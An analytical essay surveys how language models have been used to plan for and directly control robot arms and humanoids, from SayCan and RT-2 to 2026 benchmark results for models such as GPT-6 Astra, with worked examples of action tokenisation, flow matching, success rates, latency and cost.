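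The first probability came from PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. The researchers used PaLM to calculate how probable each description was as the next piece of text, rather than to write a plan. The second came from a network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate when each skill tends to work. The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, added its description to the text and repeated the process until "done" scored highest.

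Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. PaLM might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If picking one up would succeed with probability 0.05 and finding one with probability 0.9, multiplying each pair of probabilities gives scores of 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot goes to look for a sponge.

In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose suitable steps for 84% of 101 instructions and completed 74%. In a real kitchen, these figures fell to 81% and 60%. When Ahn and colleagues removed the estimates of success in the mock kitchen, the system chose suitable steps for only 67% of instructions. When they removed the language model and gave the whole instruction to the network that moved the robot, it completed none. The robot performed better with a better text predictor, completing 74% of instructions with PaLM and 61% with FLAN, a weaker language model.

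But a critic could reasonably count SayCan as evidence for the objection, because its language model generated only text. When the researchers added skills for using drawers, the system planned correctly for all 21 test requests but carried out only 33% of them.

### One token for each part of a movement

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) had the language model control the arm directly. They took models that could already answer questions about images and trained them on robot demonstrations to output movements. They called the result a vision-language-action model, and most robot models now follow this approach.

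Each RT-2 command consists of eight numbers. One indicates whether to end the task, three give the change in the gripper's position, three give its rotation, and the last gives how far it should open. All except the first can vary continuously, so the researchers divided each range into 256 equal bins and assigned a token to each bin:

bin = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value) × 256, rounded down

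Suppose one command can move the gripper up to 10 cm either way along each axis and rotate it up to 45 degrees either way. A small reach down and to one side, with a slight twist, becomes the following tokens.

| Part of the command | Value | Calculation | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the task? | no | – | 1 |
| Change in x | +3 cm | 13/20 × 256 = 166.4 | 166 |
| Change in y | −1 cm | 9/20 × 256 = 115.2 | 115 |
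| Change in z | −2 cm | 8/20 × 256 = 102.4 | 102 |
| Rotation about x | 0° | 45/90 × 256 = 128 | 128 |
| Rotation about y | 0° | 45/90 × 256 = 128 | 128 |
| Rotation about z | +9° | 54/90 × 256 = 153.6 | 153 |
| Gripper | 75% open | 0.75 × 256 = 192 | 192 |

The model's whole output is "1 166 115 102 128 128 153 192". If the robot's software converts each position number to the middle of its bin, 166 becomes 3.01 cm. With these ranges, rounding shifts a position by at most about 0.4 mm along any axis, so precision isn't the main problem with using tokens for movements.

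In training, the model receives a camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to pick up an apple, and predicts the numbers that represent the human operator's movement. The loss is the usual next-token loss. Brohan and colleagues note that this training is the same as behaviour cloning, so RT-2 can drift off course like the cloned driver near the kerb.

The loss also treats 167 and 12 as equally wrong when the correct token is 166, although 167 would move the arm to almost the same place. One version of RT-2 used the tokens for ordinary whole numbers, whose order a language model has already had a chance to learn. For another version, the researchers reassigned the model's 256 least-used tokens, so it had to learn their order from the demonstrations.

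Predicting movements as tokens helps when there are several good ways to move. If half the operators reach round a bowl on the left and half on the right, a model that outputs a single average movement will hit the bowl. A token predictor can give each side a probability of one half, pick one, and then predict later tokens that fit that choice.

RT-2 could apply what it had learned from the web to its movements. Lee describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The robot moved the can to her photograph, even though none of the robot demonstrations involved her. This is very good evidence against the claim that systems outputting tokens can't control a body at all.

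### From single commands to smooth chunks

RT-2 was slow, however. An arm with seven dimensions that receives 50 commands a second needs

7 × 50 = 350 tokens per second

The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three commands a second, or 7 to 21 tokens at one token for each of seven dimensions. A version with 5 billion parameters produced about five commands a second. At one command a second, a falling glass could hit the floor before the arm received a new command.

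Five roboticists left Google to found Physical Intelligence, whose first general robot model takes a different approach. *π0* (2024) describes a language model that processes the camera images and the instruction, with a separate component, the action expert, that produces a chunk of upcoming commands together. The action expert uses flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement by degrees. During training, the developers mix a recorded chunk of movement with random noise:

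mixture = t × movement + (1 − t) × noise

where *t* is between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement:

loss = squared distance between the network's output and (movement − noise)

For example, if the movement is a single number, 3 cm sideways, and the random starting value is −1, the direction is 3 − (−1) = +4. The mixture halfway between the two values is 1, and training pushes the network to output +4 there. To generate a movement, the system starts with new noise and follows the network's directions in small steps. Starting from −1, ten steps of 0.4 reach 3. Different noise can lead to different movements, so this method can also produce a movement to one side of the bowl rather than into the middle.

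A chunk of 50 commands for a seven-dimension arm contains 350 numbers. Generating them as tokens takes 350 predictions in sequence, while flow matching can adjust all 350 at once and finish in perhaps ten steps. Flow matching also produces continuous numbers, which helps keep the movement smooth.

Chunks don't automatically make a robot react faster, though. If a chunk lasts one second and the robot finishes it before using a new camera image, the robot can change its plan only once a second, like the slowest RT-2. Developers can let the robot replace a chunk before it ends, but the robot still reacts only as often as the model produces a plan from a new image.

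Whether π0 abandons next-token prediction depends partly on what "token" means. Its developers call any position in the network's sequence a token, including one that holds a continuous movement. But next-token prediction usually means assigning probabilities to a fixed set of possible tokens, which π0's action expert doesn't do. The action expert also generates the commands in a chunk together, so an early command can depend on a later one.

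The successor, *π0.5* (2025), combines the two methods. It first learns movements as tokens, by ordinary next-token prediction. A later training stage adds flow matching for speed and precision. Before the robot moves, the model predicts the next subtask in words.

Developers moved away from tokens at the final step because another output was more practical. This doesn't count against the format claim, which is about what tokens can express. The action expert also doesn't seem to be a new paradigm that refutes the foundation claim, because it is added to a language model and still learns by copying recorded behaviour. Sutton would object to that copying in either case.

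### What vision and language pretraining contributes

Brohan and colleagues tested a version of RT-2 without its earlier training to measure how much that training affected success with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings.

| Parameters | Training | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Robot data only, from random values | 9% |
| 5 billion | Pretraining, then robot data | 42% |
| 5 billion | Pretraining, then robot and web data together | 44% |
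| 55 billion | Pretraining, then robot data | 52% |
| 55 billion | Pretraining, then robot and web data together | 63% |

The larger model gained noticeably from continued training on web data, which the researchers think kept it from forgetting what it had learned before.

The jump from 9% to 42% exaggerates the value of pretraining, because 5 billion parameters are far too many to train from scratch on so few demonstrations. A fairer comparison is with RT-1, a 35-million-parameter model that used the same robot data without vision-language pretraining. In unfamiliar conditions, RT-1 succeeded 32% of the time, against 62% for each of the two main versions of RT-2. On familiar tasks, RT-1 scored 92% and the RT-2 models 91% and 93%. Pretraining therefore roughly doubled success in unfamiliar conditions and made no clear difference on familiar tasks.

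RT-2's advantage was larger on instructions that required knowledge from outside the robot data, such as moving an apple to a cup of the same colour or following a request in Spanish. The best version succeeded at 60% of these, compared with 17% for RT-1.

But RT-2 learned no new movements from the web. It did poorly at folding a towel, wiping with one, or grasping an object by its handle. In a tabletop test, a smaller version found the right pen, but the pen rolled off the table when the robot pushed it. The robot also pushed a banana too far from its centre of mass to control it. One would expect these failures if text and pictures convey what things are but not the forces needed to handle them. Brohan and colleagues blame the narrow range of skills in their demonstrations, and suggest that videos of people could help. V-JEPA 2 was later trained on video and had some success at picking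 things up.

The RT-2 experiments can't isolate the contribution of text, because the model's pretraining combined text with images. SayCan gives more direct evidence about language, because replacing PaLM with FLAN changed which steps the robot chose but not its motor skills. Results from both systems suggest that a language model helps a robot a lot in deciding what to do, and much less in controlling its movements.

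### Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5

Google DeepMind's newer robot models can produce a much wider range of movements. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced in July that one of them could control an entire humanoid robot, which walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans tasks that last several minutes, checks progress and tries again when a step fails. This planner is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and outputs text (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026).

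This resembles SayCan's division of labour, but the part that moves the robot is now also a vision-language-action model. Parada doesn't say in the announcement whether that model outputs movements as tokens, so its results are better evidence for the foundation claim than for the format claim.

A smaller version can learn to control a new two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. This weakens the argument from scarce data, because developers don't have to start again for each new robot. The model had already been trained on other robots, though, so the result doesn't show that 200 examples are enough to learn manipulation from scratch.

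Success with human-like hands was uneven. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports these results. The first five tasks used a five-fingered hand, and the rest used a two-fingered gripper.

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Use a dustpan | 32% |
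| Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |
| Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |

Contact is a likely reason for the gap between the two light bulb tasks, though the figures alone can't establish this. To screw a bulb in, the robot has to line up the threads and notice if they catch at an angle, whereas the threads are already aligned when it unscrews one. Precise insertion also involves contact, and the gripper did well at it, so contact tasks aren't out of reach in general.

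Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to an earlier model, depending on the type of task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The model can also fold clothes, so RT-2's trouble with towels wasn't a permanent limit of vision-language-action models. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, claims "human-level dexterity", which is hard to reconcile with a 48% failure rate on the dustpan task.

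The most publicised result comes from Mercedes-Benz factories in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them. ER tracked the overall job and 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot worked without human control and succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

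The trial ran on working production lines, which makes the result more impressive than a laboratory score. But DeepMind calls the trial a proof of concept and, as 凤凰网科技 points out, didn't disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or how fast the line ran. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

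The meaning of the 96% success rate also depends on what counted as an attempt. If each bracket was an attempt and failures are independent, the robot would fill a ten-bracket container without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time. If each full container was an attempt, the robot is much more reliable. Without the speed of the line, outsiders also can't tell whether the robot could keep up with the people who normally do the job.

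Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of post-training greatly improved the model's performance, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real production line, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026). The small drop is encouraging because skills learned in a laboratory often fail elsewhere. But a new employee could probably learn to sort brackets within a day. ARC Prize's definition of general intelligence depends partly on how much practice a system needs, so those weeks of training are evidence against the robot being generally intelligent, even if it now does the job well.

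## Language models in direct control of robots

The robots described so far all used networks trained on recorded or practised robot movements. In September 2026, researchers found that GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, could steer a robot arm without such a network.

Earlier language models had been very bad at this. In *Claude plays robotics*, published in July, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several models attempt kitchen tasks with a simulated arm by choosing one gripper movement at a time. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and many completed none. Part of the trouble was judging where things were. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a marker it could move over the gripper camera's picture to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. The model's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

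OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with pictures of detailed 3D models that Astra had made, including one of a car's transmission. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that these made people wonder whether it could control robots too. The next week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra control of a cheap robot arm with some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. After five attempts, the picture was remarkably good. Other people soon had Astra slicing cucumbers and driving a car around a car park.

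### One control cycle

RoboCurve, a start-up that builds tools for testing robots, connected Astra to two physical arms. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes how it worked:

1. One camera above the table and one on each wrist take pictures. The harness sends them to the model, along with the current state of the arms.
2. The model works out where the objects are and what to do next.
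3. It outputs seven numbers for each arm. Three give the position the gripper should reach, three give its orientation, and one controls how far it opens.
4. Conventional software calculates the joint angles that would put each gripper there, and drives the motors.
5. The cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

Calculating joint angles, which engineers call inverse kinematics, is ordinary geometry. If an arm has two 30 cm segments and its gripper must be 30 cm from its shoulder, the three lengths form an equilateral triangle, so the elbow angle is 60 degrees. The software that does this calculation has no information about blocks or bowls, so the model has to determine where to grasp and when to let go, using much the same kind of numbers that RT-2 learned from robot demonstrations.

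*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar set-up in more detail. Astra can command a movement of up to 20 cm, which the controller carries out in steps of at most 1 cm. By default, the controller stops after ten steps and reports how far the gripper still is from its target. It rejects movements that the joints can't make, but it doesn't prevent collisions or guarantee that a grasp succeeds. The model has to detect such failures itself and correct them in the next cycle.

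Models do worse without this feedback. Testers using RoboColiseum, a platform that tests robot models in simulation, removed the reports of how far each movement had missed. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of decisions per task rose from 16.7 to 35.6. When the testers removed the history of earlier cycles, Astra solved only two of four block-placing problems instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. Models in ARC-AGI-3 also did worse when the harness discarded their earlier work.

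A model can also control a robot by writing code. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared this method with direct control on a two-armed robot at Toloka, a data company. Astra first wrote a program that found the objects, built a 3D scene and planned the arm's path. In 20 scenes with several objects and containers, the program put the right object in the right container 30% of the time. When Astra instead chose the movements itself from the camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time. Most of the program's failures came from cases nobody had anticipated, and it almost always failed on odd shapes such as clamps.

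That is a good argument against code that a model writes once and never revises, but it doesn't apply to a model that can run its code, look at the result and rewrite it, as coding agents do.

### The last few millimetres

RoboCurve asked Astra to pick up a red block and put it in a bowl, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8. But Astra fit a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 trials. It often found the piece, gripped its knob and carried it to the slot, but couldn't get it in.

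Zhou and colleagues' measurements suggest that imprecise distance estimates are one reason. When Astra estimated distances from ordinary camera images, its average error in three examples was between 1.9 and 3.8 cm. An error of that size matters little above a bowl, and the model can reduce it by looking again as it gets closer, but it is far too large for a puzzle piece. Accurate depth information raised the success rate on four difficult simulated tasks from 47.5% to 67.5%, though nearly a third of attempts still failed.

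Results on RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones, are uneven in the same way. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compares Astra with 40 specialised robot policies on the simulated tasks. These are the percentage success rates of Astra and the two best specialised policies.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
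| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Long tasks | 8.3 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 7.3 |
| Unfamiliar instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |

Astra came first, and GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 0.9%. But Astra's lead came from tasks with new instructions or conditions. The specialised policies were four or five times as good as Astra at precise work. *RoboDojo* (2026) says the benchmark's training data includes the skills a robot needs to follow the unfamiliar instructions. A specialised policy that fails these tasks may therefore have learned the right movements but be unable to tell when to use them.

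These scores depend on the harness as well as the model. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) presents a robot agent that also uses Astra, but with 65% fewer tokens. The agent raised the success rate from 40% to 100% at stacking blocks as instructed, and from 4% to 34% at picking objects from a conveyor belt. Language models' low scores in September were therefore partly due to people having only just started connecting them to robots.

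RoboCurve followed its first trials with a larger comparison, *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine general models on six RoboDojo tasks with physical arms. It found that the models could control the arms directly but were not yet precise or efficient enough to finish the tasks within a practical number of actions. The title refers to Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge, though Sutton would probably object to applying it to language models.

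### Learning from an example, and from touch

Apollo 2 had weeks of post-training for its factory job, but Astra can sometimes learn from a demonstration in its prompt, without changing its weights. Zhou and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks, using demonstrations recorded in different versions of the scene.

| Added to the prompt | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% |
| Pictures of the demonstration | 64% |
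| Written description of the steps | 78% |
| Pictures and recorded movements | 82% |
| Pictures, description and movements | 86% |

In one task, Astra had to put a mug in a microwave. Without a demonstration, it kept trying to grasp from above, where the microwave's door blocked the arm. With recorded movements to refer to, it tilted the arm and succeeded, adapting the movements to the new scene rather than just replaying them. Each row covers only 50 attempts, so the difference between 82% and 86% means little. Written instructions clearly helped more than pictures did, though.

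Memory is another strength. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) tested Astra on simulated tasks in which the robot has to remember earlier events. Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts, compared with 60.8% for the best system on the benchmark's leaderboard. The reported human score is 90.5%, but the people chose from ready-made skills, so the two scores can't be used to compare physical ability.

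Touch sensors can measure forces that text seldom describes. On five simulated tasks that involve contact, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone. Images from touch sensors raised this to 30%, and the same forces written as numbers raised it to 50%. When Astra was inserting a plug, for example, it inferred from a rise in force that something was blocking the way, so it corrected the angle before pushing again. A harness can therefore partly solve the problem of missing information about force, though half the attempts still failed.

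Robot hands with several fingers are much harder to control. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot team, 2026) tested whether Astra could rotate a cylinder in a simulated hand. A policy trained by reinforcement learning for that task kept the cylinder close to the target angle 76.9% of the time, while Astra did so 0.5% of the time. Astra usually held on to the cylinder but hardly turned it. To keep an object turning, a hand has to release some fingers and move them while the others support the object's weight, and Astra couldn't coordinate this.

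Combining the two kinds of model often works better. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded 26% of the time alone and 48% of the time when π0.5 proposed movements for it to accept or correct. In the combined setup, 85.6% of the steps the robot carried out came from π0.5. On ten simpler tasks, mostly picking things up and putting them down, the combination did slightly worse than Astra alone. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts on its own and π0.5 in 18, so π0.5's suggestions were often unhelpful.

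RoboColiseum's results from October fit this pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, a difference too small to interpret without knowing the number of trials. Both beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space. A specialised policy called Paimon beat all four language models on a group of tasks that included opening doors and pouring. A model might recognise a pot but grasp it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles. 新智元's article also advertises the platform, so its wider claims about realism call for caution.

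### Household chores with a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a broader test. The company, which compares AI models, released AA-Robotics v0.1, a test with physical robot arms, in October. In November it added AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, in which a language model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, a head camera and three-fingered hands.

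For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice attempts in different scenes, during which it can write code and take notes. It then faces ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting and a different version of the task, such as a new melody to play. It starts each scored attempt with a fresh copy of its files and no other memory of practice. This tests a limited version of the learning on the job that Sutton considers essential.

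GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. All the models reached the goal in every walking test without knocking packages out of place.

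But only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher's rack in 90 attempts across all the models. The laundry task was only to load the washing machine, but no attempt ended with any laundry in it.

Critics often cite laundry, and it is still a good example of the limits of language models in direct control of robots. It's a weaker example for robots in general, since Gemini Robotics 2.5 can fold clothes. The conveyor task is also some evidence against the idea that these models can think but not handle things, because fitting a part requires some precision. Perhaps code that a model has refined through practice works better for a rigid part on a predictable cart than for a heap of clothes, which has a different shape every time. The benchmark can't confirm this, and success with a simulated humanoid doesn't guarantee success with a real one.

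### Time and money

A robot arm bolted to a table can often wait while the model computes its next action, as the games in ARC-AGI-3 did, but a walking robot falls over if it has to wait.

Berman and colleagues estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 decisions a second. The language models they tested managed 0.2 to 0.4 without any written reasoning, so they would have to become at least 200 times as fast. Most simulated tests avoid the problem by stopping the physics while the model thinks. Galbot's team had Astra plan a humanoid's body movements in detail, and 30 seconds of motion took 250 calls to the model, which lasted 39.86 seconds each on average:

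250 × 39.86 seconds ≈ 2 hours 46 minutes

After all that, the robot was still 6.5 metres from its goal.

Direct control also uses many tokens. In Galbot's RoboDojo tests, 50 attempts used 1.13 billion tokens, or about 23 million per attempt. This count may include text the model had already processed in earlier cycles, which costs less to process again. According to Toropov, one attempt to move an object into a container costs about $5.

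Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an index that combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating per system. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in robot benchmarks. By 23 November, language models held the top two places in the index, ahead of every dedicated robot model. But on the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, which uses physical robots, the best language model finished only one in ten. Each finished task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in tokens.

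Those two figures appear to include the failures. Playground calculates that a model that succeeded nine times in ten would need about three minutes and $12 per task, "purely by failing less". This calculation holds only if a single attempt already takes about three minutes and costs about $12, and one success currently takes ten attempts. Most of the time and money spent on each success therefore goes to repeated attempts.

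Playground projects that the best system could reach nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continues. At the slower pace of the last two years, it would reach about a quarter. I would not rely on the faster projection, because it rests on less than three months of data and much of the rise came from two models released eight days apart.

### General ability or training on robots

If text, images and general post-training were enough for a model to learn to steer robots, general ability transfers to the physical world more than critics expected. The result is less surprising if developers trained the model on robots, and it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle new robot bodies and tasks.

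The best evidence for transfer is that language models that code better usually control robots better too. Across 21 models in Playground's index, the rank correlation between robot control and performance on 13 coding benchmarks is 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This makes sense if the models control robots largely by writing code. But developers tend to improve coding, vision and spatial reasoning at the same time, so coding skill may not be the cause.

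*Embo-Harness* (2026) looks for signs that Astra had learned robot movements. On 20 simulated tasks, Astra's success rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, to 20.0%, when it had to give joint positions directly. The researchers conclude that its skill doesn't depend mainly on learned robot actions. The drop is some evidence that Astra wasn't trained on recordings of joint movements, but it is weak evidence against robot training in general, since a developer could just as well have trained the model to choose gripper positions.

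The newest models point the other way. In Playground's index,

odds of outscoring a rival = 10 to the power of (difference in rating / 400)

Playground fitted a trend between coding scores and robot ratings for 13 models released before October, then used it to predict the ratings of later models. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 382 points above the prediction, so its odds of beating any rival were about nine times the predicted odds. Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above, which roughly triples its odds. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, while the robot rating rose by 317 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon made a much larger coding gain over its predecessor, from 64 to 84, but its robot rating rose by only 70 points.

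Playground believes that laboratories are fine-tuning their models for robots, but says public results can't prove it. Better spatial reasoning could have the same effect, because coding benchmarks hardly measure it. Percentiles can also hide progress near the top, where a model already ahead of most others has little room to rise. Playground partly answered these objections by also accounting for a broad measure of general ability, which left GPT-6.2 Astra 362 points above the trend. Robot training seems the most likely explanation for a gap that large, but it is still a guess.

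The laboratories haven't disclosed enough to establish whether they trained these models on robotics. Berman and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in July, described a general chat model with "no robotics training", but this was months before Fable 5.2. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's work in fields such as electrical engineering to its skill with computers. In the system card, OpenAI mentions changing the mix of pre-training data as part of its alignment work. Neither statement shows whether the training included robots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company will build humanoid robots, so it has a motive to train models for them.

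The foundation claim holds whether or not the models were trained to control robots, since that would be one more kind of post-training. Whether they had such training matters more for judging how much practice a model needs with a new body. A good test would use a robot with an unusual shape and controls that no developer could have prepared for. RoboColiseum found that Astra could put away game pieces with four different robots through the same system, which is encouraging, but all four were existing designs.

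### What roboticists expect

Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra was "not very useful" for robotics at present, but that its abilities had shocked people. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that models like Astra will take over everything, because they are slow, react poorly to sudden changes and are too large to run on the robot itself. A robot that depends on a distant data centre also needs a backup in case its connection fails.

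The objection that language models react too slowly is the hardest of these to dismiss. *MotorMind* (2026) reports that a general vision-language model controlling a physical arm succeeded 95% of the time on average, including in tests where people interfered. So a model can recover from a disturbance if it has time to look again. But it can't react fast enough to catch a falling glass, and a faster model in a data centre would still be slowed by the network.

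A small policy on the robot could handle the fast movements while a large model decides what to do, as in SayCan. Berman and colleagues found that the difficulty with this arrangement is judging when the large model should intervene. On standard kitchen tasks, a specialised policy did worse when supervised by any of the language models they tested than it did alone. Mythos Preview overrode the policy too often. On three new tasks that the policy could never complete alone, however, the strongest models sometimes succeeded.

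Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated environments and training data, whether or not it controls robots itself. A model that takes half an hour to finish a task can still produce a recording of it, and a smaller network can learn from that recording to do the task at full speed. This would ease the shortage of demonstrations. It would help least with puzzle pieces and laundry, where the large model has few successes to record.
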